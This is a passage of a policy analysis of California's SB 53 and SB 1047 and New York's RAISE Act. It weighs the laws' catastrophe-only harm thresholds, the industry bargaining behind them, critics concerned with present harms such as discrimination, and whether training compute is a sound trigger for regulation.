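The prevention argument is also the best defense of the single-incident rule, although the sponsors don't seem to have used it that way. When harm builds slowly, the authorities have a chance to notice the early cases and step in. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, the first hundred can complain before it rejects the next ten thousand. The authorities get no such warning when someone releases a pathogen in an airport. But this defense works only if someone notices the early cases, and victims of automated decisions often don't know that software was involved.

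SB 53 is also a weaker tool for prevention than SB 1047, the bill Kagan was defending. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers, and Wiener described it to the committee in July as "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill."

### What developers control

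Maldonado defends a narrow definition in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. She argues that different harms come from different people's decisions, and she places discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data in a separate layer of law. That layer includes Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions, as well as Illinois's Human Rights Act. These apply to how people use a system, while frontier AI laws apply to how developers build one. Maldonado would let the two layers refer to each other but keep them distinct, so that frontier regulation doesn't become "a catch-all".

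A narrow definition is attractive partly because many other harms depend on how customers use a model. Suppose two employers use the same model to rank job applicants. One asks it to compare skills with a job description, checks the results and interviews widely. The other gives it ten years of the firm's hiring decisions, which mostly favored young men, and asks it to find similar applicants. The second employer will probably discriminate, and the developer may know nothing about it. By contrast, knowledge of how to make a pathogen more infectious is in the model's weights before any customer uses it, and the developer can test for it, train the model to refuse such requests and guard the weights against theft.

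The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made a related point about SB 53 in their September letter, which the committee printed. They complained that other companies routinely adapt a developer's model in ways that might increase the risk. They wanted the bill to make clear that the original developer had no duties over models that unaffiliated companies had substantially changed.

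Building and using a model are harder to separate than this suggests. A developer chooses the training data and rewards, and if the finished model tends to mark down older applicants, every employer that buys it will have that problem. The developer is also in the best position to find the tendency, since it can test once for all its customers. And dangerous capabilities depend partly on use, since a model with access to laboratory equipment or hacking tools can do more damage than the same model in a plain chat window.

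Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-hosted Wiener's podcast interview, accepted the distinction but drew a very different conclusion from it. He said it was perfectly reasonable for states to regulate how landlords and employers use AI, but he thought how companies build frontier models was a better subject for Congress, since it affects people in Minnesota as much as in California. On that view, California should have regulated uses of AI and left frontier development, the subject of SB 53, to Congress. Wiener answered that a state can set rules for anyone who does business there, and that he wasn't counting on Congress to act.

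The argument about control, like the one about marginal risk, does not explain why the threshold is so high. It gives a reason to treat weapons differently from hiring, but the ability to make a nerve agent is just as much a product of training when the likely number of victims is 20. It also gives no reason for the single-incident rule, since a developer could build in a flaw that does harm slowly.

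### Legal certainty

Companies would rather comply with a short list of severe harms than with an open-ended duty to prevent harm. A developer can write a test plan for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it would struggle to show that it had addressed every way a general-purpose model might hurt someone. A future attorney general could also apply such a broad duty to an offensive joke or bad investment advice. At the July hearing, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce asked lawmakers to simplify and narrow the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability. The September letter asked for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower rules, so that companies and employees would know which activities were covered.

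Wiener had his own reasons to want a text that was hard to exaggerate. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that during the fight over SB 1047, opponents had described a far more expansive bill than the one he had written, and some supporters had done the same because they were reading their own hopes into it.

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for its clear scope and for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates or government approval before release. It argues that this approach leaves room for experiments and bases rules on "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". It also warns that quarterly risk summaries could turn into box-ticking if state officials don't study them.

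By "narrow", the Reason Foundation mostly means that the law covers few companies and requires little of them. It says almost nothing about the harm threshold, and its line about demonstrated risks doesn't fit well with a law about disasters that haven't happened. The Assembly committee listed bias, deepfakes and privacy violations among the risks that had already caused real harm, and called loss of control one of the "less-established" ones. A law based only on demonstrated harm would have started with bias and deepfakes. The foundation's argument is better read as a defense of collecting information about uncertain risks before imposing heavier rules.

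Certainty is a good reason to put a number in the statute, but not to choose 50 people over 10, since both thresholds are equally clear. The single-incident rule arguably makes the law less certain because "incident" is undefined, though the July wording was even more open to dispute.

### Bargaining for votes

Narrow bills also pass more easily, and this argument has the most evidence behind it. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to liability if they skipped safety testing and something went wrong. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that this approach "didn't fly", which is why disclosure replaced it. SB 53 began in early 2025 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, protections for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after Newsom's experts had reported.

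Two months of bargaining followed. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in late August that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry. The Assembly Appropriations Committee weakened the bill on 29 August, and a second round of changes came on 5 September. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies.

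The committee's September analysis lists the concessions, and the July hearing and the trade groups' letters show who had asked for some of them.

| Change to SB 53 by September 2025 | Who had publicly asked for something similar |
|---|---|
| Dropped independent audits, due to start in 2030 | California Chamber of Commerce |
| Left out models below the computing threshold | TechNet |
| Narrowed the definitions of risks and incidents | California Chamber of Commerce |
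| Added exclusions, such as public information and federal activity | Chamber of Commerce coalition |
| Simplified disclosures and made internal-use assessments confidential | California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet |
| Excused reasonable statements made in good faith | California Chamber of Commerce, in part |
| Cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million | Unclear, though the Chamber still called $1 million excessive |
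| Raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million | Unclear; the Chamber opposed tests based on a developer's size |
| Ended the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Unclear |
| Removed contractors from whistleblower protection | Unclear |
| Barred local rules on the same risks | Unclear |

The Chamber objected to audits. Daylami told the committee that nobody understands the technology better than its developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer. TechNet's Robert Boykin complained that once a company had trained one huge model, the July draft covered all its models, including small, low-risk tools.

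The legislature rejected two of the business groups' requests, one for at least 60 days to fix violations before facing a penalty and one for permission to redact documents without giving a reason. The higher revenue test was close to the opposite of what the Chamber had argued for, since its letter warned that small companies could build dangerous models too. That concession probably came from talks with someone else. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the Newsom administration and other stakeholders.

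The changes won the bill some support and made its opponents much more restrained. In a letter the committee printed, Anthropic backed the bill and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The Chamber and TechNet still opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further, but at the September hearing their representatives spoke only briefly and thanked Wiener for his work. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. It passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it.

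In New York, Bores sent a first draft of the RAISE Act to all the major developers in August 2024, and they sent back edits. More rounds followed before and after he published the bill in March 2025. He later said in *Silicon Valley is spending millions to stop one of its own* that he thought it had passed with one vote against. After the vote, an amendment brought the act into line with SB 53. It followed industry lobbying, according to a later San Francisco Public Press report. Even though the bill was narrow, Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by venture capital and AI companies, announced that Bores would be its first target.

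Catastrophe-only bills can also lose the support of people who agree with their aim. In *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?*, Salib says he is skeptical of AI regulation in general but thinks targeted rules against catastrophe are needed. He is puzzled that other writers agree in principle and then oppose each actual bill, including the RAISE Act.

The history of SB 1047 casts doubt on how much the harm threshold helped SB 53 become law. SB 1047 also covered only catastrophes, which Kagan described as an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks". Even so, 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition, and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 has a similar harm threshold but far lighter duties. Two bills are too few to isolate the threshold's effect, and a version of SB 53 that covered discrimination might well have failed. But the biggest change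 between the veto and the signature was in how much developers had to do. The money threshold also doubled, but that happened before the bargaining of August and September.

Cutting the threshold from 100 people to 50 made the law broader, so it was not a concession to industry. Only Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, publicly challenged the number. At a hearing, she told Wiener that they were both Jewish and believed every life was sacred, and asked him where he had got 100 from. "That seems like a lot," she said. The San Francisco Public Press dates the cut to September, but it was already in her committee's July amendments, so her objection may well have caused it. Mebust told the newspaper, "We had to pick a number," and said lawmakers had to make companies understand the consequences of large-scale events.

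Nobody has explained why the drafters removed "scheme, or course of conduct". When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff why they had made particular edits and who had been involved, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions".

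## The objection that present harms are left out

In August 2024, while SB 1047 was before California's legislature, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose it. Lofgren, a California Democrat, was her party's senior member on the House Science Committee. She called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024).

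| Lofgren's objection | Wiener's answer |
|---|---|
| The bill is about hypothetical existential risks | It is about catastrophes such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, which OpenAI and Anthropic themselves take seriously |
| It largely ignores harms that AI already does | California's legislature takes bills one at a time, and other bills deal with discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation |
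| It relies on federal testing guidance that does not exist yet | A detailed federal draft exists, and the largest developers have already promised to run such tests |
| Its kill switch would ruin products built on open models | The shutdown duty ends once a model leaves the developer's possession |
| Companies may leave California | The duties apply to any developer doing business there, wherever it is based |

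Wiener was right about the kill switch. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the scope of that provision among the four most significant points that opponents misrepresented. He was also right that a risk could fall under the bill without threatening humanity's survival. But that correction does not refute Lofgren's main point, that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Wiener replied with tests and expert forecasts. One forecast came from Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Lofgren wanted evidence that a harm had happened, while Wiener thought it was enough that models were getting close to a dangerous ability.

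Wiener's list of other bills only partly answers the objection. Eight of the nine bills he named dealt with fake or AI-generated content, such as election deepfakes and sexual images. The ninth, AB 2930, addressed discrimination by requiring companies that build or use automated decision tools to assess their impact. A Senate committee later gutted that bill and its author withdrew it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Bias Bill Faces More Intense Tech Opposition* (2025). None of the nine was about the environment or job losses, though Wiener said he was naming only some of about 30 AI bills still pending.

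Lofgren asked the legislature to put the bill aside rather than asking Wiener to add the missing harms. She did like its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the two parts that SB 53 later started with. She and seven other California members of Congress then made the same complaint to Newsom and asked him to veto the bill. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Wiener calls their argument "bad-faith whataboutism".

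Industry groups used the argument too. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical". Wiener had pointed out to Lofgren that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting the bills on present harms. That is a good reason to doubt those companies' sincerity, but it doesn't answer the objection when it comes from people who want both kinds of law.

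### Critics who want more regulation

In ABC News' *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, welcomed a measure, apparently SB 1047, for trying to prevent harm before products reach the market. But she added that bias in the algorithms that set pay or decide who gets healthcare remained unaddressed. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus similarly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 but called it only "one link" in the protection people needed.

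The harms these critics have in mind are well documented. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, gives several examples. A program that hospitals used to find high-risk patients gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients because it had learned from past spending on patients' care. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Committee staff called such harms "concrete, common" and described the risks of frontier models as speculative and remote for now, though possibly catastrophic.

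In 2025 and 2026, civil rights and consumer groups kept raising present harms, but mostly in debates about federal policy. They seem to have said little against SB 53 or the RAISE Act directly. Branch (2025), testifying to a House committee for the consumer group Public Citizen, listed manipulation of consumers, threats to democracy and worsening inequality among the harms people already see. In its July 2026 *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked that civil rights protections be the foundation of any comprehensive AI law. Its requests included mandatory bias testing and liability for disparate impact, which means worse outcomes for a protected group even if nobody intended them.

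These groups came closest to addressing SB 53 in April 2025, when they commented on the draft of the expert report behind it. The Greenlining Institute (2025), a California group that works on racial and economic equity, wanted consumers to be able to report harm to a state database. It gave the example of a Black woman who gets bad advice from a mental health chatbot. The developer could learn very little from her case alone, but many similar reports might show that the training data was missing something. The institute didn't object to the draft covering catastrophes.

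Some opponents of biased AI also supported SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union and Tech Oversight California among the bill's backers. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) came from organizations that had worked for years on social media's harm to young people. They told Newsom that lawmakers had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

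Critics make four claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others. They argue that real harms deserve priority over speculative ones, and that calling a catastrophe-only law an "AI safety" law gives people a false sense of protection. Some also argue that catastrophe laws use up political attention, and some that the harm threshold reflects a judgment about whose injuries count.

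### Real harms and speculative ones

The usual reply to the priority claim is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose faulty medical software kills 100 people a year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills 100,000. Each risk then amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year. On this reasoning, the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, sums up this view in its title.

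But the calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the pathogen is 1 in 100,000, it would kill an average of one person a year, and the faulty software would be a hundred times worse. A critic can reasonably argue that lawmakers should start with the harm they can measure.

However, the evidence has moved in Wiener's favor since 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025) pointed out that several companies had reported higher risks that year of their models helping with biological threats, and that several had found people using their models in cyberattacks. More incidents involving frontier models followed in 2026.

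After these events, it is hard to call the covered risks hypothetical without specifying which part is hypothetical. If a model breaks into a computer system or escapes its developer's control, the capability is real, but the scale of the harm may still be a forecast, because a break-in that injures nobody is far from 50 casualties. The evidence on biological risks is weaker than the evidence on hacking, because a company's warning about its own model is based on tests and caution rather than attacks.

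How long to wait for better evidence is partly a matter of judgment. After the veto, Lofgren said that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, put more weight on the risks of waiting. It praised the evidence-based proposals in the draft California expert report and agreed that policy shouldn't be purely reactive, because waiting for evidence would take too long. SB 53 fits that advice better than SB 1047 did because much of what SB 53 requires is disclosure.

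If biased software is the more urgent problem, that is a reason to pass a law on it. It is a reason against a catastrophe law only if passing that law would make one on biased software less likely.

### A misleading name

New York and Illinois have "safety" in the names of their laws, so a parent who hears about them might assume they cover chatbots that talk to children about suicide. The New Republic discussed California's SB 53 alongside the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT and whose family is suing OpenAI. A single death doesn't meet the harm threshold in any of the three states.

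Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that SB 53 creates "an appearance of regulatory oversight", mainly because developers have to describe their safety work but don't have to prove that it succeeds. That would be a problem even if the law covered every kind of harm. The paper's argument about training data does concern omitted harms. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose where their data came from or how they deal with problems in it, so a model that learns from biased data will behave in biased ways, whatever its developer publishes. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also warned of a false sense of security, but he was worried about smaller models.

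The best reply is that the drafters have been open about the limits. The title of California's law mentions only transparency about frontier AI. Wiener told Lofgren that other bills dealt with the harms SB 1047 left out, and Bores told TechSpective much the same about the RAISE Act. It is plausible that people are misled, but the critics haven't shown it. A researcher could test the claim fairly cheaply by asking people whether state law protects them from biased hiring software, and seeing whether more say yes after reading a news story about SB 53. If the claim turned out to be true, a plainer title would help more than repealing the law.

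### Competition for attention

Evelina Ayrapetyan, a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) that national attention to SB 1047 had caused other important bills to be overlooked. One was AB 2013, which at first required transparency about training data for all AI systems, including automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the software used to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Lawmakers narrowed it to generative AI, which produces text and images, and both chambers then passed it unanimously.

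That is a loss for people who worry about discrimination, but Ayrapetyan doesn't show that SB 1047 caused it. She suggests another cause herself: ADMT spans so many sectors that lawmakers find it hard to regulate. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) contains evidence on both sides. Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, but also that the legislature had sent him bills on misinformation, deepfakes, online privacy and disruption to jobs that year.

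Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

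In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

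| Effect of existential-risk headlines on people's ratings | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by chance.

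The headlines made people more worried about existential risks but mostly did not make them less worried about immediate ones. In the first study, the headlines slightly increased worry about immediate risks too. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which is what distraction would produce. It only just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. So the paper's title overstates the finding a little, and the phrase in its results section, no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is more accurate.

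A survey can't show much about legislatures. A participant can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a committee has limited hearing days, and a senator can push only so many difficult bills in a session. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of news coverage and lobbying. Existential risk is also more extreme than the 50-casualty incidents in SB 53, which might distract people more or less than talk of extinction does.

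The record of state legislatures is more informative. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots that year and passed at least a dozen. Only three states have catastrophe laws. Catastrophe is also hard to campaign on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for groups that want more public engagement with AI policy. They argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting mobilization.

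Still, a dozen chatbot laws do little for someone rejected by hiring software. Present harms as a whole may get plenty of attention while discrimination gets too little. That would be a reason to press for discrimination laws, but they would be competing for attention with child safety as much as with catastrophe.

The attention claim is more convincing in Congress, where catastrophe rules can come in the same bill as a ban on other state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked one such bill's attention to catastrophic risk. But he told ArcaMax that existing state laws did far more for child safety and consumers, and that the bill didn't justify displacing them. The conflict here is between the terms of the federal bill and those of the state laws, and it exists whether or not anyone is distracted.

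### Whose injuries count

Ayrapetyan quotes a 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris, then vice president, described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" The state laws give no weight to a lost job, a refused apartment or a wrongful arrest, however many people suffer them.

Those losses fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, says in the group's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order* that biases in training data disproportionately harm Black people. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference warned in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that discriminatory AI could deny people jobs, housing and healthcare, or wrongly put them in prison. Hewitt was objecting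 to an executive order against state AI laws and Montoya-Boyer to a federal bill, but their points also apply to a threshold that leaves these harms out.

The property threshold is also biased, because it measures damage in dollars and so gives less weight to poorer families' homes. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack starts fires that destroy 1,001 homes. If each home is worth $1 million, the damage is just over $1 billion and the event qualifies. If each is worth $200,000, the damage is about $200 million and the event doesn't qualify unless more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries.

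Supporters can reply that the casualty threshold treats everyone alike, since a serious injury counts the same whoever suffers it, and that disasters tend to hurt vulnerable people most. *California Must Not Fall for Tech Industry's False Choices*, written by a young supporter of SB 1047 in the Santa Monica Daily Press, makes a similar argument, presenting the bill as a step away from a future in which AI's harms fall mainly on vulnerable groups and the young. The drafters left out discrimination because they thought it belonged in other bills, not because they thought it didn't matter.

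The argument that other bills are meant to address present harms is a good defense of the drafters' motives, but if those bills fail, it is less useful to someone who has lost his health plan.

### What a lower threshold would change

If California lowered the threshold to one death or serious injury, or $10,000 of damage, and kept the rest of its definition, the definition would cover a nerve agent attack that injured 30 people and the fires in the poorer neighborhood. The change would also partly address the complaint in Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the current standard is too high and arbitrary. It would do much less to address the objections of most other critics.

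Adam Raine's death would be enough harm to count, but it involved no weapon. A court would probably not find that ChatGPT had committed one of the listed crimes or evaded anyone's control, so the case would most likely still fall outside the listed pathways. Covering deaths like his would require either a new pathway or a separate law on chatbots.

A job applicant rejected by biased software suffers no physical injury or property damage, so no threshold, however low, would cover that case. Adding discrimination to the list of harms wouldn't be enough either, because these laws apply only to frontier models, and the hospital programs in the Assembly committee's paper were simple prediction tools, far too small to qualify. Covering them would take a law like AB 2930, which applied to both builders and users of decision tools.

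A lower threshold wouldn't free up attention for such a law, and might use up more if it led to another fight with industry. It could even make the false reassurance worse, because a law that counted single injuries would seem to protect individuals while still leaving out most of the ways AI harms them. Job losses and environmental damage, the last two items on Lofgren's list, are even further from what these statutes cover, and lawmakers would probably have to address them through labor and energy law.

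## The objection that model size is the wrong trigger

Lofgren objected to the harms that SB 1047 covered. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, his main stated objection was to the models it covered. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the main test was whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether the state should regulate models by cost and computing power, or judge "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He made three claims:

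- Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so.
- A law about only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.
- The bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It held a large model to strict standards even when the model did something basic.

The warning about false security depends on the claim that small models can also be dangerous, because a law that left out only harmless models would not mislead the public. It was also a little too strong to say that SB 1047 focused only on large models, since the bill's whistleblower rules protected employees who warned of a critical harm from a model of any size.

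The complaint about basic functions is partly right. SB 1047 would have covered a huge model that only sorted email, but it set no standards for that task. The developer's duties were about preventing critical harm, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance that customers will only use it to sort email.

Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill ignored how systems are used, since a rule about use normally takes effect only once someone is using the system.

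### Size, ability and use

Newsom's claim that small models can be dangerous calls for rules based on what each model can do, while his claim that the law doesn't account for how models are used calls for rules based on use.

| System | Rule about size | Rule about dangerous abilities | Rule about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model that drafts office emails | Covers it | Covers it if tests find a dangerous ability | Leaves it out |
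| Small specialized model that can design pathogens | Leaves it out | Covers it | Covers it only if the authorities know of a risky use |
| Small program that ranks job applicants | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Covers it |

Only the rule about use covers the hiring program. Newsom did not mention discrimination in his message, but "critical decision-making" naturally describes hiring, lending and medical care, the source of most documented cases of biased software. A law based on his complaint about use would have looked much more like AB 2930, the failed bill on automated decisions, than SB 1047.

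A rule about use works well for employers and banks because they operate openly, regulators can inspect them, and rejected applicants can sue them. But it works badly against terrorists, as Ari Kagan argued in defending SB 1047. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that if companies may build unsafe systems, restrictions on their use can't be enforced against either the users or the systems themselves. A rule about use would also miss the risks from models that a company runs only internally.

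Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how models are used is a good argument for a second law on automated decisions, but it gives little reason to reject a law on catastrophes.

### Size as a first filter

Supporters of the bill answered the point about small models by saying the law should start with the largest models and be widened later. California Compute, an unofficial website about the state's AI bills, argues that vetoing a bill because it leaves out smaller models amounts to opposing any bill, since none can anticipate every future risk. The site quotes an open letter to Newsom from AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and current and former employees of AI companies. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could feasibly test for them.

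The experts whom Newsom commissioned after the veto looked at the problem in more detail. Bommasani and colleagues compared four things that a law could measure:

- the developer, for example its staff or revenue
- the cost of building the model, including training compute (the total number of operations used in training)
- the model's results in tests of dangerous abilities
- the model's impact, such as how many people use it, or whether they use it in hiring, housing or health care.

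They recommended choosing a metric that fits the law's purpose, then asking when it can be measured, how reliably, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute does well on timing, because a company planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations knows from its own budget that it will exceed the threshold. The company can't know whether the model can help make a nerve agent until the model exists, or which employers will rely on it until after release. Some duties, such as guarding the weights against theft, have to begin before either point.

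But Bommasani and colleagues also concluded that training compute "should not be used alone". It doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it, and engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. If lawmakers use it at all, the experts thought it might work best as a cheap first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

The experts found tests of risk and measures of impact promising but not ready. Nobody had settled which tests were reliable enough to base a law on. Developers who publish their models' weights may not know who is using the models. The experts also pointed to an earlier AI policy in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many decided they were not.

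The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the experts' draft, defended thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow and proportionate. But it warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to go out of date.

A first filter needs a second stage, but the state laws barely have one, because no test result can bring a model into their scope or take it out. European officials, by contrast, can designate smaller models individually. An early version of SB 1047 came closer to having a second stage. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a model could also qualify under that version because of what people could reasonably expect of it. The bill Newsom received no longer included that route.

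### How well training compute tracks danger

Training compute is a fairly good guide to general ability among models of the same generation. Epoch AI tested this by hiding the known training compute of a handful of models and estimating it from their scores on standard tests. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, while the models' training compute varied by a factor of about 50. The exercise left out reasoning models, which do much of their computing when they answer a question, and general test scores don't measure danger.

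A better check is to see which models their own developers warned about. Bommasani and colleagues listed several warnings from the first half of 2025, and Epoch AI's list from about the same time has rough figures for some of those models.

| Model | Warning sign | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards | 3.4 × 10^25 |
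| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Anthropic added those safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them | 1.5 × 10^26, probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Passed Google's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks | Probably above 10^25; no figure |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Outperformed 94% of expert virologists | Probably above 10^25; no figure |

The safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. All four models came from companies with enormous computing resources, which supports the claim that new dangers appear first in large models. But the 10^26 threshold doesn't match these models well. One was probably well below it, and another could have been on either side. The model most clearly above it, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, is not among the experts' examples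 of rising risk.

The danger also spreads to smaller models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined more than 5,000 models and found that the size needed for competitive test scores had fallen by up to ten times in a year. Its simulations suggested that people could run many harmful campaigns on ordinary consumer hardware. This is good evidence that abilities spread to smaller models, though "size" means that of the finished model, not the computing used to train it. The simulations also concerned what the paper calls social harm, which is very different from the harm a nerve agent could cause.

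For training itself, the Reason Foundation uses the rule of thumb that efficiency doubles every 16 months:

```
operations needed after t months = operations needed at first ÷ 2^(t/16)
```

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train. After 32 months, a developer could reproduce it with 10^26, and soon afterwards with too few operations to come under these laws. The state would have had almost three years' notice, because the laws would have required the first developers to assess the risk and publish a summary. That seems to me the strongest practical case for a size trigger, but the notice helps only if legislators act on it in time.

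One quicker way for developers to get below the compute threshold is distillation, in which a company trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less computing. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) suggests that California may need to count the teacher's training compute too. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but Maldonado points out that the 2026 amendment dropped that rule to match California's wording.

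Curl also worries that the law could cover companies it shouldn't. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, and the compute from the original training counted, Airbnb might technically become a large frontier developer. The statute's wording probably excludes such companies, but Airbnb could not easily calculate the total anyway, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute.

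Several capable models fall below the threshold without any such maneuver. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, note that SB 53 would not cover the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Yet federal testers found them far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety rules, than similar American models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes DeepSeek as close behind OpenAI on some tests while using a fraction of the training compute.

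Newsom's worry about specialized models is harder to assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. Epoch AI looked for biology models and found none that had reached 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. So Newsom was right that the bill would have missed them, but this doesn't show that any of them was as dangerous as a frontier model.

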